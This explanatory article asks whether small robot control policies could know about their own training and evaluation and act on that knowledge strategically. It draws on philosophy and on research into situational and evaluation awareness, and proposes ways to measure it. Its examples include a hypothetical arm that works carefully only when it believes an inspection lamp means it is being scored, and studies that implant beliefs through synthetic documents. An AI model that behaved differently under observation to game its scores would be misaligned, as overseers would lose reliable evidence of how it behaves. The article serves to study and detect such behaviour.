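# Knowing about one's own training and acting on it strategically in small robot policies

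## What is a small robot policy, and what is there for it to know about its training?

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Since 2023, many robotics groups have built policies from vision-language models, which are networks trained on web images and text that can answer questions about a picture. Further training teaches the network to output motor commands, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works and traces the development from RT-2, a 2023 model with 55 billion parameters that ran on a cloud service, to models with under one billion that run on a consumer graphics card. Here, a small robot policy means a VLA with up to about 8 billion parameters that can run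 on the robot's own computer.

A table-top robot arm might be told to put a red cube on a blue one. The language model inside its policy learned from web text, which probably included some account of how engineers train robots, which benchmarks they use and how they check a system before release. The policy could use this information, for instance to stack cubes carefully during a test and do something else afterward, only if the model held the relevant facts and those facts affected the motor commands. Whether this happens depends largely on how the model is built and what data it receives at each stage of training and deployment.

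### One call to the model

SmolVLA is a small robot policy that Hugging Face and several partners released in 2025 (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025). It takes in the robot's camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's joints. A vision encoder turns each image into 64 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The instruction becomes text tokens, and the joint state becomes a single token. The language model processes all of these tokens as one sequence. For speed, SmolVLA uses only the first 16 of the model's 32 layers. The vision encoder and language model together form the backbone, which is the pretrained part of the policy and the source of whatever the policy has learned from the web.

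The action head then turns the backbone's features into a batch of motor commands called an action chunk, which in SmolVLA holds 50 consecutive actions. The head is trained by flow matching. The software blends a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε in the proportion τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1, and the head learns to predict the difference between the noise and the demonstration. In use, the head starts from pure noise and turns it into a usable chunk in ten steps. On real arms, Shukor and colleagues let the robot carry out the whole chunk before the model received new images. At 30 commands a second, the robot moves for about 1.7 seconds without new images.

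Most of a policy's input is images. For π0, an earlier and somewhat larger policy, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) reports 768 tokens in the vision encoder, 800 in the language model and 50 in the action head. Subtracting the 768 image tokens from the language model's 800 leaves about 32 for the instruction. Anything a policy works out about its circumstances therefore has to come mostly from images.

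*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 open models and sorted them by how they generate actions. Some use flow matching, some produce the whole chunk of actions in one parallel pass, and some produce it token by token, as a language model writes words. A few first write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought. Models that use flow matching or a single parallel pass can go from camera image to movement without producing anything readable in between.

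The four models below appear often in research on small policies. NVIDIA makes GR00T N1.7, the company Physical Intelligence makes π0.5, and OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, retrained version of the open model OpenVLA. The figures come from Xu and colleagues. The chunk lengths are the settings each model uses on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Model | Parameters | How it generates actions | Actions per chunk |
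|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | flow matching | 50 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | flow matching | 16 |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | flow matching | 50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | parallel pass | 8 |

These totals are larger than the part of each model that could have learned anything from text. About 100 million of SmolVLA's 450 million parameters belong to the action head, and the backbone of GR00T N1.7 is a 2-billion-parameter model. The developers' own papers also did not show that such models fit on a robot. Kadam and Parsa found that every VLA whose paper names its hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor, apart from the on-robot part of one split system. Xu and colleagues provide the evidence for on-board use. They ran all 18 models on two compact computers of the kind robots carry, though many ran too slowly to keep up with LIBERO's controller.

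### What each stage of training and use would show the robot

In the first stage, web pretraining, the backbone learns from images and text while people oversee it by choosing the data and monitoring the training error. No robot is involved yet, so there is no sensor data. If a policy's training included text about robot testing, that text most likely came in at this stage. LIBERO's paper and code date from 2023 and are public, so the training data for a 2025 backbone could easily have included them. This is an inference from dates, and it doesn't establish how much a small network retained.

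The model is then fine-tuned, which means trained further on narrower data. For robots, this is usually done by imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task by steering a robot through it and the model learns to reproduce their actions. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability that the policy π assigns to the recorded action chunk a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. The objective has no term for success or reward, so whatever the demonstrator did counts as correct.

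People control this stage of training by choosing the demonstrations, and the model's inputs contain little evidence of that choice. Shukor and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets shared by hobbyists and laboratories. Some of the original instructions were useless ("Hold", "Up", or an unfilled placeholder), so the team had another model rewrite them as short descriptions of the action. The policy therefore receives recorded camera footage and a sentence describing the task, such as one about cubes. An operator's hand might appear in the footage, but nothing in the input labels it as training.

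Developers differ a good deal in how they treat the backbone. SmolVLA's developers froze it and trained only the action head, which leaves the web-trained parameters unchanged. Black and colleagues instead trained the backbone on robot data mixed with captioning, question answering and other web tasks. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. How much of a backbone's earlier knowledge survives such training is a separate question.

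Some policies then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward based on how well the attempt went, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Among the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, only seven have any distinctive design choice after pretraining, and not all of those use rewards. Their leading example is RECAP, a method that Physical Intelligence applied to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. It combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. On the hardest task, it more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failures.

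Oversight is much closer here, since someone or something judges every attempt and an expert may take over. The reward usually goes to the training software and never appears in the robot's camera images. RECAP is a partial exception because it trains the policy with an additional input alongside the images. This input, the advantage, is derived from success and measures how much better than expected an action turned out. It would not, however, tell the policy whether anyone is watching.

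Developers then evaluate the policy, often in a simulator. Shukor and colleagues ran SmolVLA ten times on each of LIBERO's 40 tasks and scored each run 1 for success or 0 for failure. On physical arms they gave partial credit, with half a point for grasping a cube and half for placing it. Kadam and Parsa describe two larger schemes. AutoEval runs real-robot trials day and night, detecting success and resetting the scene without human help. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions compare two policies without knowing which is which. This blinding guards against the evaluators' bias but doesn't hide the test from the policy.

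*XPolicyLab* (2026) defines a common interface for 42 robot policies and uses it both in simulation and on real robots. Each observation sent to the model consists of camera images, joint states, the positions of the robot's parts, the instruction and optional metadata, with no field for a score or reward. Messages that reset the scene or end a trial go to the software that hosts the model, not to the model itself, and the reset clears any memory of the episode.

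The content of the input may reveal a test even when its format does not. Simulated images look different from photographs, and a test bench may have the same table and lighting every time. Signs that build up over time are harder to use because most VLAs, as Kadam and Parsa note, receive input only from the current moment. Such a policy cannot notice that the cube has returned to its starting place for the tenth time.

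In deployment, oversight may come from an owner in the room, a user who corrects the robot, or a company that reads its logs. A person can appear on camera and a correction can arrive as text, but neither input shows whether the company is reading the logs. A home setting doesn't show that testing is over, either. Black and colleagues evaluated π0.5 in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training data, on tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. A test in a stranger's kitchen could look the same on the robot's cameras as ordinary work there.

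### Three kinds of fact

Some of what a policy might know about its training doesn't depend on the particular robot. For example, reinforcement learning rewards success, developers test models before they release them, and supervision tends to be lighter after release. A great many web documents contain these facts in some form.

Other facts are more specific, such as that LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks and uses a simulated Franka arm, and fewer documents contain them. It is also easy to mistake a policy's adaptation to a benchmark for knowledge of it. Kadam and Parsa report a test in which OpenVLA and π0, which both scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, fell to 0% after the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. The policies had evidently fitted their movements to the layout, which gives no reason to think that they held the fact "this is LIBERO" in any form they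 could apply elsewhere.

Declarative knowledge of training includes both general and specific facts that the model can state or that a researcher can read from its activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

Other facts are about the policy itself, such as "an evaluator is scoring this episode". The web documents used to train the backbone cannot contain this fact, because the episode had not happened yet. The model would have to infer it during the episode from the general fact that developers score robots in simulators, knowledge of what a LIBERO scene looks like, and the current camera image. The result would be self-locating knowledge, which means knowing that a fact about some kind of system is true of oneself, here and now. Similarly, a driver may know that police run speed checks on a particular road without knowing whether the van ahead contains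 a camera.

Most small policies output motor commands and cannot answer questions, so researchers cannot simply ask them which of these facts they hold. Researchers can instead use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies probes to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and recovers which object the current instruction names as the target. This shows that the method works on policies of this size. But the target had just been in the input, so it is far easier to find than a fact about robot testing left over from pretraining, let alone a belief that a test is under way.

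### Robots with two levels

Many robots divide the work between two models. A larger one looks at the scene and decides what to do next, and a small policy moves the arm. In Hi Robot, one of the systems that Kadam and Parsa describe, a vision-language model takes open-ended requests and live corrections from the user and turns them into short subtasks for a π0 controller. They write the general case as a product:

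π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) × π_high(z | I₀…I, ℓ)

The planner π_high takes the instruction ℓ and the images up to the present, I₀…I, and outputs an intermediate command z. This command may be a phrase such as "pick up the plate", a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal. The small policy π_low takes z, the current images I and the joint state q, and outputs the action chunk A.

This arrangement changes where knowledge about training could be held. The planner may be much larger than the policy, may run on a remote server and can keep a history, so it has a better chance of recognising a test. Its conclusions can affect the arm only through the command z. A command like "pick up the plate" is too short to convey a theory about evaluators, but a planner that took the session for a test could choose different subtasks, and the small policy would carry them out without knowing anything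 about testing.

The division between the two levels is not always clean. π0.5, by Black and colleagues, uses one network for both. It first writes a subtask and then generates actions from it. A planner can also be small. MemER, a system with a memory of several minutes, uses a planner with 7 billion parameters, which would count as a small policy if it moved the arm itself. Kadam and Parsa mention a much larger system, Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon, which controls robot arms by planning the task and writing and running control code. Because a large language model makes the decisions there, evidence about how such models behave under test applies to it much more directly than to the policies in the table.

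## How does knowing about training differ from acting on it strategically?

A backbone could hold a lot of information about robot testing without any of it affecting how the arm moves. Philosophers have argued about a similar gap since Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, separated knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but still plays badly.

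In Ryle's account, a player can know the right maxim and still fail to use it. It may not occur to him when he needs it, he may not see that it fits the position, or he may not know how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would have to apply that one too, and each added maxim would raise the same problem. Ryle concluded that knowing how to use facts cannot consist of knowing more facts.

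Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a counterexample. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it but still doesn't know how to swim. Defenders of the view answer that the pupil knows the relevant fact, but that knowing how to swim requires knowing it under a "practical mode of presentation". One defender, Pavese, compares this to a computer program that breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. Critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces knowing how under another name.

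Both sides of the dispute accept that a pupil can know facts about swimming and still sink, and for robots this point matters more than the dispute itself. Similarly, a backbone might answer every question about robot testing without holding any of the answers in a form the action head can use. A good score on a quiz about training is therefore weak evidence that the robot acts on what it knows.

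Conversely, Ryle points out that a person can know how to perform without ever having encountered the relevant facts. The encyclopedia entry describes HM, a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery but got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Someone had to explain the task to him again before each trial, so some philosophers think that stated facts still played a part. The policies that fitted their movements to LIBERO's layout may similarly have acquired a skill without knowing the relevant facts.

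Using knowledge strategically means choosing actions because of what one believes about oversight and its consequences for a goal. This requires a goal as well as the skill to apply a fact. Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something doesn't cover motive. For example, a driver can know exactly how to slow down for a speed camera but keep to the limit everywhere.

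### Knowing that a fact is about oneself

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define situational awareness for language models. A model M is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. M knows the full development process of models like M, including training, testing and deployment, in technical detail.
2. M can recognise which stage of that process it is in.
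3. M's knowledge of both is self-locating.

They explain the last condition with the example of an amnesiac. Brad Pitt wakes up unable to remember who he is and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but if the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine, he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is the man in the story.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker on every lap because the sack was his own. Perry knew where he was and what time it was, but he still had to locate himself among the messy shoppers of the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* explains. Similarly, a robot arm could have an accurate clock and a map of the building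 and still not know that it is one of the arms that someone is testing.

The definition requires "technical detail", by which Berglund and colleagues mean the understanding of a human machine-learning engineer. A robot could game a particular test while knowing far less, perhaps only that a certain lamp means someone is scoring it.

Their appendix restates the definition in terms that a researcher could test. A model knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every way of asking whether the proposition is true. The self-locating condition becomes

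knows_M(argmax_y R(y | x) = ŷ) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

Here x is an input, y is a possible output and R is the reward. In words, if the model knows that ŷ is the output that would earn the most reward, then it produces ŷ. Berglund and colleagues don't claim that this is an especially good formalisation, and it fits robots badly. A policy that outputs only motor commands cannot answer "Yes", so by this test it knows nothing. The formula also requires a model to act on its knowledge to count as situationally aware. A robot that recognised a test and knew which movements would score best, but carried on as before, would not qualify. The informal definition requires only the knowledge, so it separates knowing from acting.

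### From a stored fact to a movement

Suppose a robot arm packs glass jars into crates. Its developers occasionally score its work, and they switch on an inspection lamp above the bench whenever they do. They described this procedure in a public document, which ended up in the backbone's training text. Six things have to happen for the arm to handle the jars more carefully under the lamp as a strategy.

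1. The backbone stores the fact that developers score such arms under a lamp. If this fails, the backbone can only guess when someone asks it about the procedure.
2. The fact comes up without a prompt. The instruction is "pack the jars" and doesn't mention inspection. When this link fails, the backbone gives the right answer to a direct question, but the fact plays no part while the arm is working.
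3. The policy applies the fact to itself. Otherwise it is in the amnesiac's position, with accurate information about arms of its type and no connection to the jars in front of it.
4. It recognises the present stage from sensor data. It might miss the lamp or mistake sunlight for it. Berglund and colleagues note that some stages may look identical to a model, in which case nothing could tell them apart.
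5. It connects that stage to consequences for a goal. A poor score might lead to retraining, for example, and retraining would have to matter to something the policy pursues. If this link is missing, the policy registers the test and behaves as usual. Imitation learning doesn't obviously supply such a goal, since its objective only measures how closely the policy matches a demonstrator.
6. It chooses its motor commands accordingly. Failure here could mean that the action head ignores what the backbone has worked out. It could also mean that the arm simply lacks the skill and drops the jar while attempting to be careful.

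A model acts strategically only if every link in the chain holds. If each of the six links held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The 80% is only illustrative, but a model could similarly do well on every separate test and still rarely act strategically.

The six links describe what information has to be present and what it has to affect, and they needn't be separate thoughts. Ryle argued that people can act intelligently without first telling themselves what to do, and the encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob without thinking about doorknobs. A flow-matching policy could in principle go through the whole chain without producing anything a person could read.

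Experiments on language models give some reason to treat the links separately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) implanted beliefs by synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true. In early runs, the models reliably stated the new belief when asked about it but often failed to recall it unprompted while working on a task. The team changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent, but unprompted recall stayed low in some settings.

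Recognising a test is also separate from mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the text suggested a real user or an evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could distinguish questions in an honesty benchmark from ordinary chat messages. In every model, the probe at its best layer ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random chat message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates that figure, but a control with random directions suggests that the probe detects a real difference.

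The models almost never mentioned being tested. Another language model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to draw a comment, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations in the test-like direction, several models commented more often. The information could therefore influence what the models wrote, though it usually didn't.

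The two smallest models, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, are about as large as the biggest small robot policies, so a backbone of that size could plausibly register a test described in text. Recognising a test from a lamp in a camera image is a different problem, and Heidari and colleagues measured what the models said about tests but not whether they behaved better during them. In other language-model research, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reads the existing experiments as suggesting that detecting an evaluation and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls for separating recognition, verbalisation and action.

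### How to measure knowledge and use

Declarative knowledge of training is the easiest part to measure. A researcher asks the backbone multiple-choice questions about how developers train and test robots and calculates

K = A − c

where A is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing. With four options per question, a backbone that gets 75% right has K = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If the policy can no longer answer in words, a probe's accuracy can take the place of A, provided that the researcher also checks how well a probe does on random directions or shuffled labels. Ryle's stupid chess player would do very well on K. The question itself does the work of bringing the fact to mind, so the measure covers storage and leaves out everything after it.

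The oversight flip compares behaviour in two conditions:

F = P(b | monitored) − P(b | unmonitored)

P is the rate of some behaviour b, such as setting each jar down slowly. If the arm does this in 90% of scored trials and 30% of unscored ones, F is 0.60. Small samples can produce a flip by chance. With 20 trials per condition and a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the standard error of F is about 0.16, so a difference of 0.2 would be weak evidence of a real change in behaviour.

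Belief sensitivity keeps the scene the same and changes only what the model believes about it:

S = P(b | x, belief B₁) − P(b | x, belief B₂)

The observation x is the same on both sides. B₁ might be the belief that someone scores the arm whenever the lamp is on, and B₂ the belief that nobody does. To estimate S, a researcher trains two copies of the policy, one on B₁ and the other on B₂, and runs both in the same scene.

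Højmark and colleagues developed a stricter version of this for language models that write code. They found that a model told what the automated grader rewards may infer that users or developers want the same thing. A change in behaviour could then come from a wish to please the user. They call this belief transfer, and they deal with it by setting the grader against another authority:

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

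R is the rate of a feature f, such as double quotation marks, in the model's code. In one copy's training documents, the grader G prefers f and the developer D prefers ¬f, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. If the first copy's R minus the second's is positive, the model follows the grader's preference. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show a model complying, because a model could imitate that.

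The difference is reported in log-odds, with logit R = log(R / (1 − R)), because a raw difference understates changes near the extremes. Rises from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but in log-odds they are about 0.4 and 2.5, which better reflects how much harder it is to remove most of the last few exceptions.

### Why a flip is not yet a strategy

A robot can behave differently when watched for reasons unrelated to a score. The people who recorded the demonstrations may have moved more carefully when the lamp was on, and the policy may have learned to do the same. The lamp could cause glare, which makes the cameras less reliable and the movements hesitant. Monitoring may also put a person near the bench, so a robot that slows down around people will slow down more often when someone is watching.

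The encyclopedia entry describes a human case of the same kind. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie taps on the packet without noticing whenever she smokes, and the tapping infuriates him. She reliably annoys Joe without knowing how to annoy him. A robot can likewise produce good test results through a habit that happens to have the right effect.

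Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only when it represents its grader, or some other form of oversight, and its beliefs about that oversight guide what it does. An older boat-racing program falls outside this definition because it needed no concept of a scorer to learn to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Reasoning about oversight isn't enough either, because a model may think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

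A robot may be acting strategically even if it behaves the same when it is watched and when it is not. If the developers reward exactly the behaviour they intended, a model that pursues the score will act the same as one that pursues the task. A robot that believes someone is always watching will also show no change. If a model can write, its failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it isn't acting strategically. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that knowledge of how evaluations are designed can make models act more safely without any mention of a test.

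### Four robots under the lamp

Imagine four versions of the jar-packing arm. Reader has read the document about the inspection lamp but never connects it to its own work. Spotter makes that connection, and a probe on its activations can detect when it believes the session is a test, but its movements stay the same. Mimic has never read the document. It slows down under the lamp because its demonstrators did. Performer slows down under the lamp because it believes that someone is scoring it and that a good score serves its goal.

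The developers then train all four on documents stating that the lamp now comes on only for lighting maintenance, with no scoring and nobody near the bench. They question each backbone to confirm that it has learned this, then run the arms under the lamp again. The numbers in the table are invented for the example. K refers to knowledge before the new documents, and "slow" means the share of jars the arm sets down slowly.

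| Robot | K | Slow, lamp off | Slow, lamp on | Flip F | Slow, lamp on, new belief | Belief sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Spotter | 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Mimic | 0 | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 90% | 0 |
| Performer | 0.50 | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 30% | 0.60 |

Only Performer changes its behavior, because it slowed down for the sake of the score and has no reason to be slow once it believes there is no score. Reader has one more fact that it doesn't use. The probe on Spotter may stop detecting a test, but Spotter's movements never depended on what the probe detects. Mimic slows down in direct response to a bright patch in the image, regardless of the lamp's purpose.

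Reader, Spotter and Performer would all get the same result on a quiz, and a comparison of scored and unscored sessions would not distinguish Mimic from Performer. Even the two measures together could mislead. If Mimic had also read the document, it would do well on the quiz and show a large flip, but its knowledge would not be the cause of the flip.

Performer responds to the lamp because the lamp is its only evidence of scoring. If the developers scored it with the lamp off, it would be as quick and careless as on days when it isn't scored. This lets them see how it behaves when it has no evidence of scoring, but only if they know which sign it relies on.

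The new belief needs careful wording, because "maintenance" alone might suggest a technician with hands near the crate, and even a robot that ignores its score would have good reason to slow down for that. Training on any new documents could also disturb the policy's movements, so the developers should teach another copy an irrelevant fact about the lamp, such as who made it. Performer might have slowed down because it took the scoring as a sign that its owner wanted care. To test whether it was following the score or its owner's wishes, the developers could teach one copy that the scorer prefers slow placement and the owner prefers fast, and teach another the reverse.

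A belief sensitivity of zero would be harder to interpret on a real robot than in the table. Højmark and colleagues tested their method on language models, including an open one with about 120 billion parameters, and used about 20 million tokens of training text per copy for each pair of opposing beliefs. A small backbone might learn the new belief well enough to answer questions but fail to recall it while packing jars. Performer would then keep slowing down under the lamp, and its belief sensitivity would look the same as Mimic's.

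## How much about robot training does a small backbone hold, and what survives fine-tuning?

A robot policy can use information about robot testing from its training text only if its backbone stored that information and kept it through fine-tuning. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a document, and its loss on each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. When a sentence names the robot arm in LIBERO, a model that can only narrow the answer to eight equally likely makes has a loss of 3 bits (log₂ 8) on that word, while a model that has stored the fact has a loss close to zero. If the training data contain 1,000 such sentences, storing the fact once takes little capacity and saves about 3,000 bits of loss, so training pushes the model strongly towards storing it.

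The same few points about reinforcement learning and evaluation appear in papers, course notes, code repositories and forum posts, mostly in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, count every statement of a fact as one exposure, whatever the wording. They think a single pass through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, might expose a model a million times to the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States. They give no figure for robotics, where even the most general facts must appear far less often.

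### How many facts would fit

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much language models store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The city of work follows from the employer and the other details are random, so the information is easy to count. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, and the choices among 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers add about 31 more. One person's details therefore take about 47 bits, not counting the name.

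In experiments that varied the number of people and the size of the model, a model could store about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit after 100. The models could also answer questions such as when a person was born, so they weren't just reciting the biographies.

At 2 bits each, SmolVLA's 0.45 billion parameters could hold 0.9 billion bits. If everything worth knowing about how engineers train and test robots came to 10,000 facts of 100 bits each, it would take up 1 million bits, or about 0.1% of that capacity. Allowing 100 bits per fact is generous, since a whole invented biography takes 47 bits.

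This estimate needs correcting, because SmolVLA's action head, with about 100 million parameters, was not trained on web text. The other 350 million parameters include the vision encoder, so the language model is smaller than that. Web text also mixes useful facts with a lot of material that contains none. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, the models stored a twentieth as much about the people as they did from the same 100 exposures without junk.

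| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Share taken by 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 450 million parameters, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 900 million bits | 0.11% |
| Without the action head, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 700 million bits | 0.14% |
| Without the action head, 100 exposures | 1 | 350 million bits | 0.29% |
| Without the action head, 100 exposures among junk | 0.05 | 17.5 million bits | 5.7% |

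The last row may be too pessimistic for robotics. Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a marker, like a website's name, at the start of each useful passage cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Much of the text about robot testing comes from recognisable sources such as paper archives and code repositories, which might help in the same way.

Later measurements of the constant have come out both higher and lower. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they used random strings, so their figure describes raw storage rather than facts a model can use. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that memorised random labels. Neither figure would change the estimate much. Unlike the facts in invented biographies, a few real facts are very common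 and most are rare, but *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that storage scaled similarly on data skewed like this.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) raises a more serious objection. It argues that a model's real capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude below its parameter count, because training discourages pure memorisation and more structured knowledge takes up most of the room. At a hundredth of a bit per parameter, SmolVLA's 350 million parameters would hold 3.5 million bits, and the 10,000 facts would need 29% of them. A small model would then probably leave out many of those facts. The most general ones would still fit easily, since fifty facts at 100 bits each take only 5,000 bits.

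Shrinking a model to run on a robot can reduce its capacity further. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from how much information models store per parameter that facts are spread across all layers, so SmolVLA may have lost some facts when its developers kept only half the layers. Developers also compress models by storing each parameter in fewer bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, using 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

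### What small models actually recall

A model may have room for a fact and still not learn it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026, not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested recall with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Models with under a billion parameters scored close to zero on the third tier, while the best large model reached 97%. This gap partly results from how Li chose the questions for that tier, which were ones that a 32-billion-parameter model got right and a 7.6-billion-parameter model from the same developer got wrong.

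Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that release date made no detectable difference to factual recall after accounting for size. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, but a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure contest by reasoning.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts recall from a model's size and the topic's frequency together, so a small model can still do well on common subjects, which may include machine learning. Li left out questions about machine-learning researchers, reasoning that their work is so prominent in training data that it would inflate the scores, but didn't measure this effect. A backbone of half a billion parameters can probably recall that reinforcement learning rewards success, but it is much less clear that it can recall how many tasks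 LIBERO has.

### What robot fine-tuning removes

What the backbone learned from the web may not survive training on robot demonstrations. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Blind Your VLA* with VL-Think, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm has to put a carrot on the board showing the picture named in the instruction, such as the yield sign or the odd number. The carrot always lies where the arm can grasp it, so failures should mostly come from not recognising the picture.

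One study compared OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. Prismatic can't move an arm, so it was given the opening image and asked whether the named board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

| Subject of the pictures | Prismatic (base model) | OpenVLA (robot policy) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
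| Public information signs | 62% | 24% | −38 |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% | −30 |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | −21 |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | −19 |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | −7 |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% | −2 |
| Colours | 69% | 69% | 0 |

Some of the gap might come from clumsy arm movement, because the two models answered in different ways. Clumsiness is unlikely to explain much of it, though, since OpenVLA did as well as Prismatic on colour, which required the same movements. If each scene had three boards, as the format of Prismatic's answers suggests, random choices would be right about a third of the time. OpenVLA scored below that on five of the eight subjects.

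Kachaev and colleagues suggest that knowledge of colour survived because it helps with control and appears throughout robot data. A robot can't follow an instruction to pick up the red cube unless it can tell red from blue, so fine-tuning keeps that ability in use. Hardly any demonstration depends on the meaning of a laundry symbol. If they are right, facts about how developers score robots should be as easily lost as the meanings of laundry symbols, because a policy can match a demonstrator's movements without them. This is a hypothesis, which could be tested by adding road signs to the robot data and checking whether knowledge of them then survives.

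OpenVLA does even worse when it has to answer in words. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 12 standard tests of image understanding, and it scored zero on ten. One of these was MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which Prismatic scored 38.8% and guessing would earn about 25%. Zero is far below chance, so OpenVLA had evidently stopped producing usable answers, and its score gives little indication of which facts it retains.

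The evidence from inside the model is mixed. Kachaev and colleagues plotted the models' features for cups, bottles and knives and found three separate clusters in Prismatic but heavy overlap in OpenVLA, though such plots are only rough evidence. They also trained linear probes to sort images into 100 categories. Accuracy was 79.9% on the published OpenVLA and 77.5% after further fine-tuning on a new set of robot tasks. The further fine-tuning therefore removed little of what linear probes could detect, but this comparison doesn't cover the larger step of training Prismatic into OpenVLA.

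### Keeping the knowledge in the first place

One remedy, used for π0.5, is to mix web data into the robot training, but it hasn't worked reliably. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, π0.5 scored 10.0% on questions about text in photographs and 4.6% on questions about documents. MolmoAct, a 7-billion-parameter policy with a similar mix of data, scored 57.5% and 58.7% on the same two kinds of question but only 2.0% on questions about science diagrams.

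Freezing the backbone, as SmolVLA's developers did, prevents fine-tuning from erasing its knowledge. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) names TinyVLA as another such design but objects that a frozen model can't fully adapt its features to controlling a robot. The paper reports no scores for the knowledge that either design retains.

The results of fine-tuning depend on which parts developers freeze. When Kachaev and colleagues froze only OpenVLA's vision encoder and fine-tuned the rest, the success rate was 1% to 5% across 13 test conditions, compared with 23% to 81% for ordinary fine-tuning. They think the fixed visual features no longer suited the parts that were changing. SmolVLA's developers froze both the vision encoder and the language model, and their policy still learned to control an arm.

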